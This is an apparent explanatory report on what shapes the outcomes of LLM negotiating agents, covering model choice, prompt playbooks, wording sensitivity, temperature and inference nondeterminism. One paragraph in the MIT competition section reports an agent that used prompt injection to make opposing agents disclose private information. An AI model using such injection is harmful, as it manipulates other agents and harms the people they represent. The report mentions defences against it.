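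Of the other four models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini left more to the buyer without messages, while Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash left slightly less. A simulation should therefore match the real negotiation in whether the agents can send messages. For example, testing GPT-5-mini without messages would overstate the buyer's share in a negotiation with messages by about nine points.

Deployers can also choose how much a model reasons before it replies, a setting the counterparty can't see. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 in self-play at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning shortened the negotiations from 2.95 rounds to 2.53. The buyer share fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). For this model, guessing the setting wrong would make a price forecast only slightly less accurate. Liang and Xu did not run this test on any other model.

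Knowing the model helps more in predicting whether an agent will accept a bad deal. One side lost money in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, although the prompt forbade it. These are the only two of the nine models that do not reason before answering, and the rates for the other seven were at or near zero. One buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units that it could expect to resell for $2,161, and wrote in its private notes that this left a small profit. A counterparty who recognised one of these two models could expect such mistakes, unless the deployer had added a program that checks the profit before the agent agrees. Because both models are also among the oldest in the set, the experiment can't show that the lack of reasoning is the cause.

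When buyers opened, the quantity they asked for usually revealed the private information in their prompt, which was whether their demand was high or low. Buyers with high demand asked for 78 units on average, and those with low demand asked for 42. Sellers who opened proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand. A rational seller would have designed the offer so that buyers with high and low demand responded differently, so the sellers' behavior here is easier to predict from observing the models than from theory.

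Liang and Xu expect the differences between providers to persist in some form, but they expect the particular shares to change as companies update their models. They do not know which part of training produces the differences.

### Patterns in other bargaining games

Models also differ in other bargaining games. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), six models bargained over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, with 20 games for each pairing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but did poorly as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles. GPT-4.1 clearly outperformed GPT-4.1 mini, although the two score similarly on general benchmarks.

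A model's profile in one such game may not hold when the private values change. Ríos and colleagues varied the surplus from 10 to 90 and had each model negotiate with a copy of itself 20 times at each size. The seller got more than half of small surpluses, and the buyer got more than half of large ones. The switch came at about 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a surplus of 57, a counterparty who knew the model could predict which side tends to do better, but only if she also knew the surplus, which depends on a reservation price she can't see.

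Ríos and colleagues also found that opening offers strongly predict final prices. They ran 100 self-play games for each of two models, drawing the seller's value at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80. They expressed each price as a fraction of the distance between the two values. The rank correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They interpreted this as anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it.

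The correlations probably overstate anchoring, because the opening and final prices are both expressed as fractions calculated from the same two private values. If a seller always opened at 50 and settled at 45, the two fractions would still rise and fall together as the private values changed. To show that the opening price affects the final price, an experiment would need to vary the opening price at random while holding the private values fixed.

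Opening prices cluster on round numbers, especially 50, across a wide range of seller values. A counterparty could learn this pattern by running the model, which would help her predict the first offer. But the more often sellers open at 50 regardless of their costs, the less she can infer from that offer about the lowest price they would accept.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine older models in every combination to bargain over real electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount from the retail price by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The buyer's model made a large difference in Liang and Xu's flagship pairings, so this imbalance may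 be specific to the game or to the older models.

The budget in the buyer's prompt also affected the price. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers five budgets, from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and told them to get the lowest price they could. The average discount was nearly nine points larger at the lowest budget than at the highest. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a buyer with a budget below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first offer they could afford.

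Many of these buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary. Some sellers then set their offers close to that figure even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. Four of the nine models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen2.5 models) paid more than the retail price at least occasionally when the budget was high, but the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. A seller that recognised the buyer's model could therefore predict whether asking about the budget was likely to lead to a price above retail.

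## One model instructed by hundreds of people

Liang and Xu wrote every prompt in their experiment themselves, so it can't show how much an agent's results depend on who instructs it. On that question they cite *Agentic Interactions*, in which Imas and colleagues had many people write instructions for the same model. Researchers at MIT ran an international competition with a similar design. In both studies, agents' results depended heavily on the instructions people wrote. This seems to contradict Project Deal, where instructions about manner made no clear difference.

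### A used car and a strategic playbook

Every negotiation in the car-sale experiment was over the same Camry and the same $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. Imas and colleagues asked for a "strategic playbook" that would still work if the details of the sale changed, and showed participants good and bad examples. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their prompts.

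Each author's bonus was the average surplus their two agents won, divided by 1,000. An author whose agents won half the surplus in both roles would get $2, and one whose agents won all of it would get $4. In an ordinary sale, two sellers using the same model might get different prices because one needs the money sooner. Here every seller had the same trade-in value and the same reason to want a high price, so differences between authors should come from how they instructed their agents, not from what they wanted.

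That reasoning holds only if the bonus gave everyone the same goal. Winning three quarters of the surplus instead of half was worth one extra dollar. Some people may have cared more about a fair deal than about the dollar, or may not have thought the dollar was worth another round of testing.

People also negotiated the same sale directly with one another, in real time and under the same general rules. Imas and colleagues found that the agents' deals varied about as much as the people's, and possibly more. They should have varied less if sharing a model made agents behave alike. The outcomes spiked at zero, from failed negotiations, and at an even split.

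To test whether sampling alone could explain the spread, Imas and colleagues had each agent negotiate with many counterparties, since one good price might come from luck or a weak opponent. Some authors' agents consistently got better prices than others' across many opponents. Luck can't explain that pattern, so the researchers rejected the idea that sampling alone produced the variation.

A buyer in this experiment who knew the seller's model would also have known his reservation price, since it was $18,000 for every seller. She still could not have predicted whether his agent would hold out for $21,000 or accept $19,000. To predict that, she would have needed the prompt or a record of how the prompt's author's agent had behaved before.

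### What the prompt and its author explain

Imas and colleagues tried to predict how much surplus an agent would win, using the text of its prompt. They converted the prompts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and used a statistical model to link those numbers to the surplus. The embeddings explained 63% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 16.9% for measured characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts, such as gender and personality.

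A prompt's embedding predicts results much better than its author's characteristics do. If results typically differed from the average by $1,000, predictions based on the author's characteristics would typically be off by about $910, and predictions based on the embedding would be off by about $610.

The two percentages overlap, so they shouldn't be added. The agents had no information about their authors' characteristics, so those characteristics could affect the results only through what people wrote. Most of what the embeddings explain must come from differences in the prompts that the measured characteristics don't capture. Two people of the same age, gender and personality can have different ideas about how to open a negotiation, or one can spend longer testing.

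The 63% may overstate how well the embeddings would predict the results of new prompts. An embedding usually has hundreds of numbers or more, and a statistical model with that many inputs can fit chance patterns in the data as well as real ones. The reliable test is to fit the model on some authors' prompts and predict the results of other authors' prompts. Imas's slides don't mention such a test. They also don't specify whether the 63% refers to single deals or to each agent's average over many opponents. Averages contain less noise, so the prompt would explain a smaller share of the variation in single deals.

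Each author submitted one prompt per role, so knowing who wrote the prompts, and for which role, identifies the texts. In the same set of deals, the authors' identities must therefore explain at least as much as the embeddings do. This is useful to a counterparty, who may well know which company she is dealing with even if its prompt is secret. If she has dealt with the company's agent many times and the prompt hasn't changed, those deals reflect whatever is in the prompt.

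At a first meeting, she has no such record. The best she can do is collect a range of plausible playbooks, perhaps by asking many people to write one, and run the counterparty's model with each. She would learn the average result and how widely the results vary, but not which playbook most resembles the one she is facing.

Experience with human negotiators may mislead someone trying to predict how an agent will negotiate. Imas and colleagues found that the relation between people's gender or personality and their results sometimes reversed when agents negotiated for them. They also found that people varied considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goal. A skilled haggler could lose to a timid one who writes more precise prompts.

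Imas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with better models and found "not much of a difference." This suggests that the prompts' effect was not just the result of one weak model following instructions erratically. It doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant, because if both agents in each negotiation got the better model, any bargaining advantage would largely have cancelled out. Project Deal measured the gains from Opus by comparing people who had it with people in the same market who didn't.

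Detailed playbooks may also leave the model less to decide. An agent told to open at $21,500, concede $300 at a time and stop at $19,800 will behave much the same on any model that can follow those instructions. An agent told only to get a good price has to choose all three numbers itself, and models choose differently, as Liang and Xu's nine models did under a single prompt. This explanation would account for both results, but the experiment doesn't test it.

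### The MIT competition

The car-sale experiment had one scenario, in which agents negotiated only the price. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition with several scenarios and far more negotiations. Its 278 participants, recruited from more than 40 countries through LinkedIn and negotiation courses, produced 451 agents, which negotiated with one another 180,098 times. The main text does not name the model that ran the agents, but participants competed by writing prompts, so nobody could win by choosing a better model.

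The MIT competition took its format from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the 1980s invited experts to submit strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had all the strategies play one another. Participants first practised in a test environment where agents haggled over a used lamp. Their agents then negotiated over the price of a table, a task participants hadn't seen, so they could see whether their prompts worked only for lamps. After seeing the results, they had five days to revise their prompts for the final round.

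The final round had three scenarios, and each agent faced every other agent twice. One was the sale of a chair, where every dollar one side gained was a dollar the other lost. The other two were a rental agreement and an employment contract, each with several issues to settle, so both sides could gain by conceding on whatever mattered less to them. For example, a landlord who cares mainly about the rent might let a tenant choose the moving date. Vaccaro and colleagues measured how much an agent won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the counterparty was and how many turns the negotiation took.

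They had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts as a check. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. To relate these ratings to the results, Vaccaro and colleagues fitted the equation

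result = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

Here β₁ is the expected difference in results between two agents whose prompts are equally dominant but differ by one point in warmth, and β₂ is the expected difference when the prompts are equally warm but differ by one point in dominance. The error term covers everything else, including the rest of the prompt, the opponent and chance.

### Warm agents reached more deals

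Across all negotiations, agents with warmer prompts won more for themselves, created more joint value and left their counterparties more satisfied. Agents with more dominant prompts also won more in the price negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that the effect of warmth depended on how dominant an agent was.

In negotiations over several issues that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more. The overall advantage of warmth came from reaching agreement more often. For example, a warm agent that makes a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earns 50 points per deal would average 45 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that makes a deal in 75% and earns 55 points per deal would average about 41.

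Some of the difference in terms may come from which negotiations ended in a deal. If cold agents walk away from unpromising negotiations that warm agents would settle on modest terms, the warm agents' average deal will look worse even if both bargain equally well. The comparison of all negotiations avoids this problem because it includes the ones that failed.

Predicting the final price therefore depends on predicting whether there will be a deal. If the seller's agent has a cold prompt, a buyer who estimates the price correctly may still overestimate her expected gain, because she hasn't allowed for the risk of no deal.

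Some of this information appears during the negotiation. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed thanks more often and used more positive language. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations were more likely to end without a deal. A counterparty can observe these behaviors without knowing the prompt, but by the time a conversation is long, she has little time left to use that information.

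A friendly manner can also be misleading. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "Therapist 2.0", whose author told it to put building rapport above everything else and, in the same prompt, to use whatever it learned from listening to get as much value as possible. It reached deals easily and did well for itself. A counterparty could have seen from its first messages that it was warm, but not how hard it would bargain.

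By contrast, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it won little for itself. If both agents ran on the same model, as seems likely, knowing which model it was would have given no reason to expect such different results.

### How far prompts separated winners from losers

The best prompts did well on several measures. The one that earned the most points in multi-issue negotiations told its agent to prepare before saying anything, by working out its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep this reasoning private. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and second among all agents for the satisfaction of its counterparties. MIT Sloan describes the overall winner, "NegoMate", in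 much the same way.

Luck is unlikely to explain such rankings. NegoMate took part in nearly 400 negotiations, and averaging that many independent results reduces the random error to about a twentieth of the error in a single result. However, many other prompts may have been almost as good, because a percentile shows an agent's rank but not how far ahead of the others it was. In a field of several hundred, a small improvement can move an agent up many places.

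An instruction to prepare might also make less difference to a newer model. Seven of the nine models that Liang and Xu tested reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. If the model used in the competition did not, NegoMate's author was asking for something that many current models do by default, and NegoMate's lead over simpler prompts could shrink on one of those models.

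Another successful agent relied on prompt injection, the use of text that another model mistakes for instructions. It got its counterparties to disclose private information and was among the best at winning value for itself. But it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterparty satisfaction, which counted in the competition's rankings. Vaccaro and colleagues note that developers can defend agents against such attacks through training and the prompt. An agent's vulnerability therefore depends partly on its base model and partly on instructions that outsiders cannot see.

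The satisfaction ratings in the competition came from a model rather than people. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared such ratings with people's, the correlation was 0.576, which means the two shared about 33% of their variance. The ratings are therefore only a rough guide to how satisfied a human would have been. The results for deals and points don't depend on them.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth or dominance to prompts at random. People who asked for empathy may also have written clearer instructions or tested them more carefully, in which case some of the apparent benefit of warmth came from their skill. To isolate the effect of warmth, an experimenter would have to compare warm and cold versions of the same prompt that were otherwise identical.

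Warmth can help predict better results even if it didn't cause them. A counterparty can use the association to estimate her chance of a deal, as long as the agents she meets have authors similar to those in the competition.

### Why Project Deal seems to disagree

Project Deal's results are compatible with those of the two experiments in which many people wrote prompts. Anthropic tested one feature of its participants' prompts, whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining. Imas and colleagues' 63% covers the whole prompt, including opening offers, the size of concessions and when to walk away. A request for toughness could make no difference to the price even if the rest of the prompt largely decided it.

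Anthropic produced Project Deal's prompts from short interviews, while people in the other two experiments wrote, tested and revised their own. Differences in machine fluency could easily have affected the results of those two experiments. Project Deal's common procedure probably removed many of these differences, since someone who would have written a confusing prompt still got a usable one.

The MIT results on dominance are more comparable to Project Deal's, because both concern how agents negotiate. The two sets of results do not clearly conflict, since Project Deal's estimates for aggressive instructions were imprecise. With 69 people, Anthropic could easily have missed an effect that appeared across 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations.

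Vaccaro and colleagues' participants also had reasons to try extreme approaches. They were competing for public recognition, access to a training program and free admission to a conference, and their agents met strangers' agents only in the competition. Few people would tell an agent to be ruthless when it is selling a plush dog to a coworker. If nearly everyone's instructions fall between friendly and slightly firm, even a large effect of ruthlessness will not appear in the data.

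Two agents that couldn't agree in the MIT competition also had nobody else to turn to in that negotiation, whereas a seller's agent in Project Deal that drove one buyer away could sell to another. Warm agents did better in the competition because they reached more deals, so in a market with many possible partners, warmth should help less and a demanding agent should lose less. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by running the same prompts in both settings.

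A buyer can rehearse a sale by simulating the seller's agent with a generic prompt. If the agent probably runs on a few lines from a short interview, the simulation could come reasonably close. If a specialist has spent a week refining the agent's prompt, the simulation will show how the model negotiates by default, which may differ greatly from how this agent negotiates.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

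Even without these differences, it would be a mistake to compare the 63% for prompts with a percentage for models from another experiment, because each percentage depends on how widely the experimenter let the factors vary. If an experiment uses only one model, differences between models explain 0% of the variance in its results, even if replacing the model would have changed every price by thousands of dollars.

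An example with invented numbers shows how much the experiment's design matters. Suppose the seller's price is $300 above the average with model A and $300 below it with model B. A short request to be firm or friendly moves the price $200 either way, a good or bad playbook moves it $500, and chance moves it $400. The table shows what four experimenters would report if each used the listed options equally often. The results are calculated as in the earlier example with eight sales.

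| What the experimenter varies | Model's share | Instructions' share | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, short style requests | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| Two models, full playbooks | 18% | 50% | 32% |
| One model, full playbooks | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| Two models, one fixed prompt | 36% | 0% | 64% |

The agents behave the same way in all four experiments, and replacing model A with model B always costs the seller $600. But the first experimenter would conclude that the model matters about twice as much as the instructions, while the second would conclude that the instructions matter nearly three times as much as the model. The third and fourth experimenters could not compare the two.

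Project Deal resembles the first row because it had two models and mostly brief requests about style. *Agentic Interactions* and probably the MIT competition resemble the third row. The money-holding game resembles the fourth because every holder had the same instructions. Liang and Xu's 90% for patience has the same limitation, since a narrower range of patience figures would have produced a smaller share.

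Effects measured in dollars are easier to apply across experiments. The statement "Replacing this model with that one lowers the price by $600" remains true in every row of the table where the experimenter used both models. To forecast from such effects, a counterparty needs to know how much models and prompts vary among the agents she meets. She learns almost nothing new by identifying an agent's model if nearly all of them run on the same one, however strongly it affects prices, but the model could be the most useful thing she learns if the agents run on many different models with similar short prompts.

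Even effects in dollars may not carry over if models respond differently to the same instructions. Suppose a firm playbook raises the price by $1,000 on model A and has no effect on model B. An experimenter would conclude that playbooks are very important after testing only model A, but useless after testing only model B. This dependence of a prompt's effect on the model is called an interaction. An experiment with one model includes the interaction in the prompt's effect, and an experiment with one prompt includes it in the model's effect, so each can overstate the importance of the factor it varies.

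An experimenter could separate the three effects by collecting several hundred playbooks, running each on several models against the same opponents, and repeating every pairing a few times. Imas and colleagues' check with better models is a step in this direction. The full experiment would also show whether the people whose playbooks do best on one model still do best on another. If they do, a counterparty could still use what she has learned about a company's agent after the company changes its model. If they don't, she would have to start again with each new model, even if the company kept the same prompt.

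## Prompt wording, stake size and repeated runs

Some people word their prompts to win, but an agent's results also change for reasons nobody intends. Even if the buyer of the Camry correctly guesses everything the seller told his agent, including his reservation price and opening offer, she won't have guessed his punctuation or the standard text his app's maker puts before his instructions.

### Dividing money under different prompts

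In a dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. The giver gains nothing by giving, so the game shows how a model treats another party by default. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the game while varying the system prompt, the amount or the unit.

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, changing one at a time and otherwise using a short default prompt and $10. The system prompts were an empty one, three short defaults such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four longer ones from the chat products of DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The amounts ranged from small whole numbers to figures with 20 decimal places, and the units included several currencies, liters of water and kilograms of rice. In each condition,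 a model answered ten neutral wordings of the task ten times each at a temperature of 1.0, giving up to 100 answers.

Most models usually split the money evenly. When models didn't, they mostly gave away more than half. People give away less, about 28% on average according to an earlier review of human experiments.

| Model | Effect of the system prompt | Effect of amount, unit or wording |
|---|---|---|
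| Claude 3 Haiku | Very little | Very little |
| DeepSeek V3 | More generous under DeepSeek's own prompt | Very little |
| GPT-4.1 mini | More generous under DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts | No clear shift reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | More generous under DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts | Large |
| Grok 3 mini | No clear shift reported | Erratic |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Shifts even between short prompts | Somewhat erratic |
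| Llama 3 70B | Described both as shifting and as stable | No clear shift reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No clear shift reported | No clear shift reported, but keeps more than half more often than the others |

Einwiller and colleagues present these results as plots without stating averages, so the direction of each shift is clearer than its size.

The prompts that made models more generous came from general chat products. A deployer who gives a model a long general-purpose prompt may therefore change how it divides money without meaning to, and a buyer who rehearses with a one-line prompt would miss the change. The exact wording of that line shouldn't matter much, since the short prompts made little difference to any model except Mixtral. The effect of a long prompt also depends on the model. DeepSeek's prompt changed GPT-4.1 mini's choices but not Claude 3 Haiku's.

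Gemini gave away a larger proportion as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. Someone who tests this model with small sums could therefore be misled about how it would handle buying a car. GPT-4o-mini had a similar weakness in Liang and Xu's supply contract, where its buyer share rose sharply when they doubled the resale price.

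Chance could account for some of the erratic behavior. Einwiller and colleagues attribute much of Gemini's variation to wording, but their plots pool the ten wordings with the ten repeats of each, so they don't show how much the answers varied when the wording stayed the same. They also had each model convert its own free-form answers into numbers. If a model misread some of its answers, its behavior would appear to have changed when it hadn't.

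The shifts may be smaller in a real negotiation, because a negotiating agent's prompt nearly always gives it a goal and the dictator game's prompt didn't. In Sadab and colleagues' game, the agents holding $100 were told to keep as much as possible, and they gave away far less than half on average. The two experiments used different models, but the single sentence about the goal probably explains much of the difference in how much the agents gave.

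### Whether newer models are less sensitive to wording

Researchers call this kind of variation prompt sensitivity, and most of what they know about it comes from questions with right answers. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested changes to formatting alone, such as capital letters, spacing and the separators between a label and its text. On one task, these changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the best and worst format was typically 6.4 points and reached 56. A format that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so finding the best format for one model doesn't solve the problem for the rest.

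Rewording the prompt had large effects too. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with the worst of several equivalent prompts than with the best. Its scores varied slightly more than those of the smaller 7B version.

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored most of the answers twice, once with a rigid automatic method and once with another model judging whether the meaning was right. The rigid method could mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. With the model as judge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates on one set of science questions fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

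A model's overall score can stay steady across prompt templates while its individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions from each of six test sets, with one model answering each set. All 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the verdict, even though the model always chose its most likely next word. The verdict changed on 12% of the short factual questions and 48% of the graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That is fair for overall scores, but someone predicting a single answer would be wrong more often than the steady averages suggest.

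Newer models are still sensitive to some changes to the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the models they tested under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six test sets.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Stray characters before or after the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
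|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected most of these models, and stray characters lowered the accuracy of the two commercial ones by less than two points. That looks like an improvement on the 6.4 points typical of GPT-3.5 when formatting changed, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Changes that damage the words themselves still lower every model's accuracy. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more fragile than it usually is. But reasoning didn't help Claude Opus 4.5 much: under three of the most harmful changes to words, its accuracy fell by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without.

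Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in correct and incorrect answers came from differences between versions of the same question. If a model gets a question right in a fraction p of the versions, the variance for that question is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model gets every version right or every version wrong. Averaged over questions, this variance made up more than about 25% of the total for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the others. The figures include some chance variation, because each version ran only once.

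A 25% share of the variance can arise when fewer than a quarter of the answers change. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a quarter of that is 0.0225. If every unstable question were answered correctly in half of its versions, each would contribute 0.25, so 0.0225 / 0.25 = 9% of the questions would be unstable.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of that family of models, argues that the models are still sensitive to prompts, but in a different way. Newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but their behavior can still change with phrasing, turn structure, the requested output format and the tools available. A simulation of a seller's agent could easily differ from the real agent in all of these.

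Bargaining may well be more sensitive to wording than these tests are. Training pushes a model towards the correct answer to a test question however someone phrases it, but the Camry has no single correct price between $18,000 and $22,000.

### How temperature works

Even with an identical prompt, sampling can change an agent's choice. The model gives every possible next word a score s, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

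p(word i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T).

If the only options are "accept" and "reject", this simplifies to

p(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)),

where d is the score for "accept" minus the score for "reject". The table shows the probability of accepting for a slight preference and a strong one.

| Temperature | d = 0.4 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 88% | Almost 100% |
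| 0 (always take the higher score) | 100% | 100% |

Temperature matters most when an agent only slightly prefers one option over another. A seller's agent that strongly prefers to accept $21,500 will accept it at any of these temperatures, but its answer to an offer of $19,500 may depend heavily on the temperature.

A temperature of zero doesn't always produce an agent's most common decision, because the decision can depend on the words that come before it in the reply. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0, the seller's agent begins its reply with "Thanks" 60% of the time and "Well" 40% of the time. It accepts the offer in 40% of the runs that begin with "Thanks" and 90% of those that begin with "Well", so it accepts 60% of the time overall (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9). At a temperature of zero, it always begins with "Thanks" and then always rejects. A buyer who rehearsed at zero would therefore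 expect the agent to reject the offer, even though it accepts in most runs at 1.0.

### Why identical requests can still differ

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary slightly from one request to the next. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

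*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains that the order of addition changes with how busy the server is. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how its processors divide up the sums. The seller's agent could therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight, even though other customers' text never enters its prompt.

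The AI company Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The company then rewrote the software so that the batch size (the number of requests processed together) no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which gives providers a reason not to use it.

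These rounding differences have larger effects on models that reason at length. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for one reasoning model and less than 2 for each of the two models without reasoning. Yuan and colleagues found that a reasoning model's two most likely next words are often nearly tied. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. A long chain of reasoning contains many such near-ties, and each one can change the text that follows. Using more digits in the arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

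A buyer who runs an open-weight model on her own hardware can make her rehearsals exactly repeatable, but she can't do this for the seller's agent, because its provider chooses the hardware and batch sizes. Rounding probably affects prices much less than ordinary sampling does, since the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace mean much the same thing. But neither Thinking Machines nor Yuan and colleagues tested negotiations.

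### Stable averages and unstable deals

Average results in negotiation can be very steady from run to run. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiation tasks about online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. The agents agree on a price and on terms such as delivery speed or lease length. All the results come from self-play, in which the same model plays both sides.

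The main score rewards deals that create a large total gain, divide it evenly and come quickly. A valid deal in round t scores

0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 320 × b × s),

where b and s are the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest total gain possible. The highest score is 100, for a perfect and equal deal in the first round.

Liu and colleagues ran all 160 tasks with three random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws. The table gives the average score and its standard deviation across the seeds. The last column is a rough estimate of how much the score on a single task varies between runs.

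| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Implied standard deviation for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.1 | 0.9 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 1.2 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9 | 1.0 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.8 | 1.7 | 22 |
| InternVL3-38B | 23.1 | 2.0 | 25 |

Chance moved the averages by only a point or two, while Gemini scored nearly 7 points more than GPT-5.4 and 17 more than Qwen. The half-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude is too small to distinguish from chance. Temperature made little difference. On 32 of the tasks, at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, Gemini scored between 41.9 and 42.6 and Qwen between 24.1 and 24.5.

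Individual deals vary much more than these averages. If chance affects each task independently, the standard deviation for one task is typically about 12.6 (√160) times that of the average. With only three seeds, these estimates could easily be off by a factor of two.

Suppose Gemini and GPT-5.4 each make one attempt at a task on which Gemini has its usual lead of 6.7 points. Their scores have standard deviations of 11 and 15, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 19. If the scores were normally distributed, Gemini would do better only about 64% of the time.

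In the temperature test, Liu and colleagues compared the average score at each setting, not how much repeated runs of the same task differed. Lowering the temperature could make each deal more repeatable without changing the average, so the test doesn't show that temperature is irrelevant to a single deal.

The main score also doesn't show who got the better deal. If the buyer gains 60% of the largest possible total and the seller 20%, the score before the discount for time is 58.4, and it stays the same if the two gains are reversed. Liu and colleagues also report separate scores for buyers and sellers. These were about as steady as the main score, but they too are averages over 160 tasks.

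### How small differences grow in a conversation

Every message in a negotiation becomes part of the text that both agents read next, so one random draw can affect everything after it. Suppose the seller's agent opens at $21,500 in some runs and $20,500 in others, a difference of one digit. If the buyer's agent replies with $18,500 either way and the two then tend to meet in the middle, the price moves towards $20,000 in the first case and $19,500 in the second. If the buyer told her agent to pay no more than $19,800, whether the agents reach a deal also depends on that digit.

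Many differences between runs don't matter. An agent that writes "Thanks for your offer" instead of "I appreciate your offer" may still name the same price. Two conversations can also start differently and end in the same place, especially if both agents tend toward an even split. The differences most likely to matter are those that change a number or end the conversation.

The more messages a negotiation has, the more likely it is to depart from the rehearsal. If each message has a 90% chance of repeating the offer made in the rehearsal, all eight messages of a four-round negotiation will match only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In AgenticPay, the average number of rounds ranged from 3.2 to 6.6, depending on the model.

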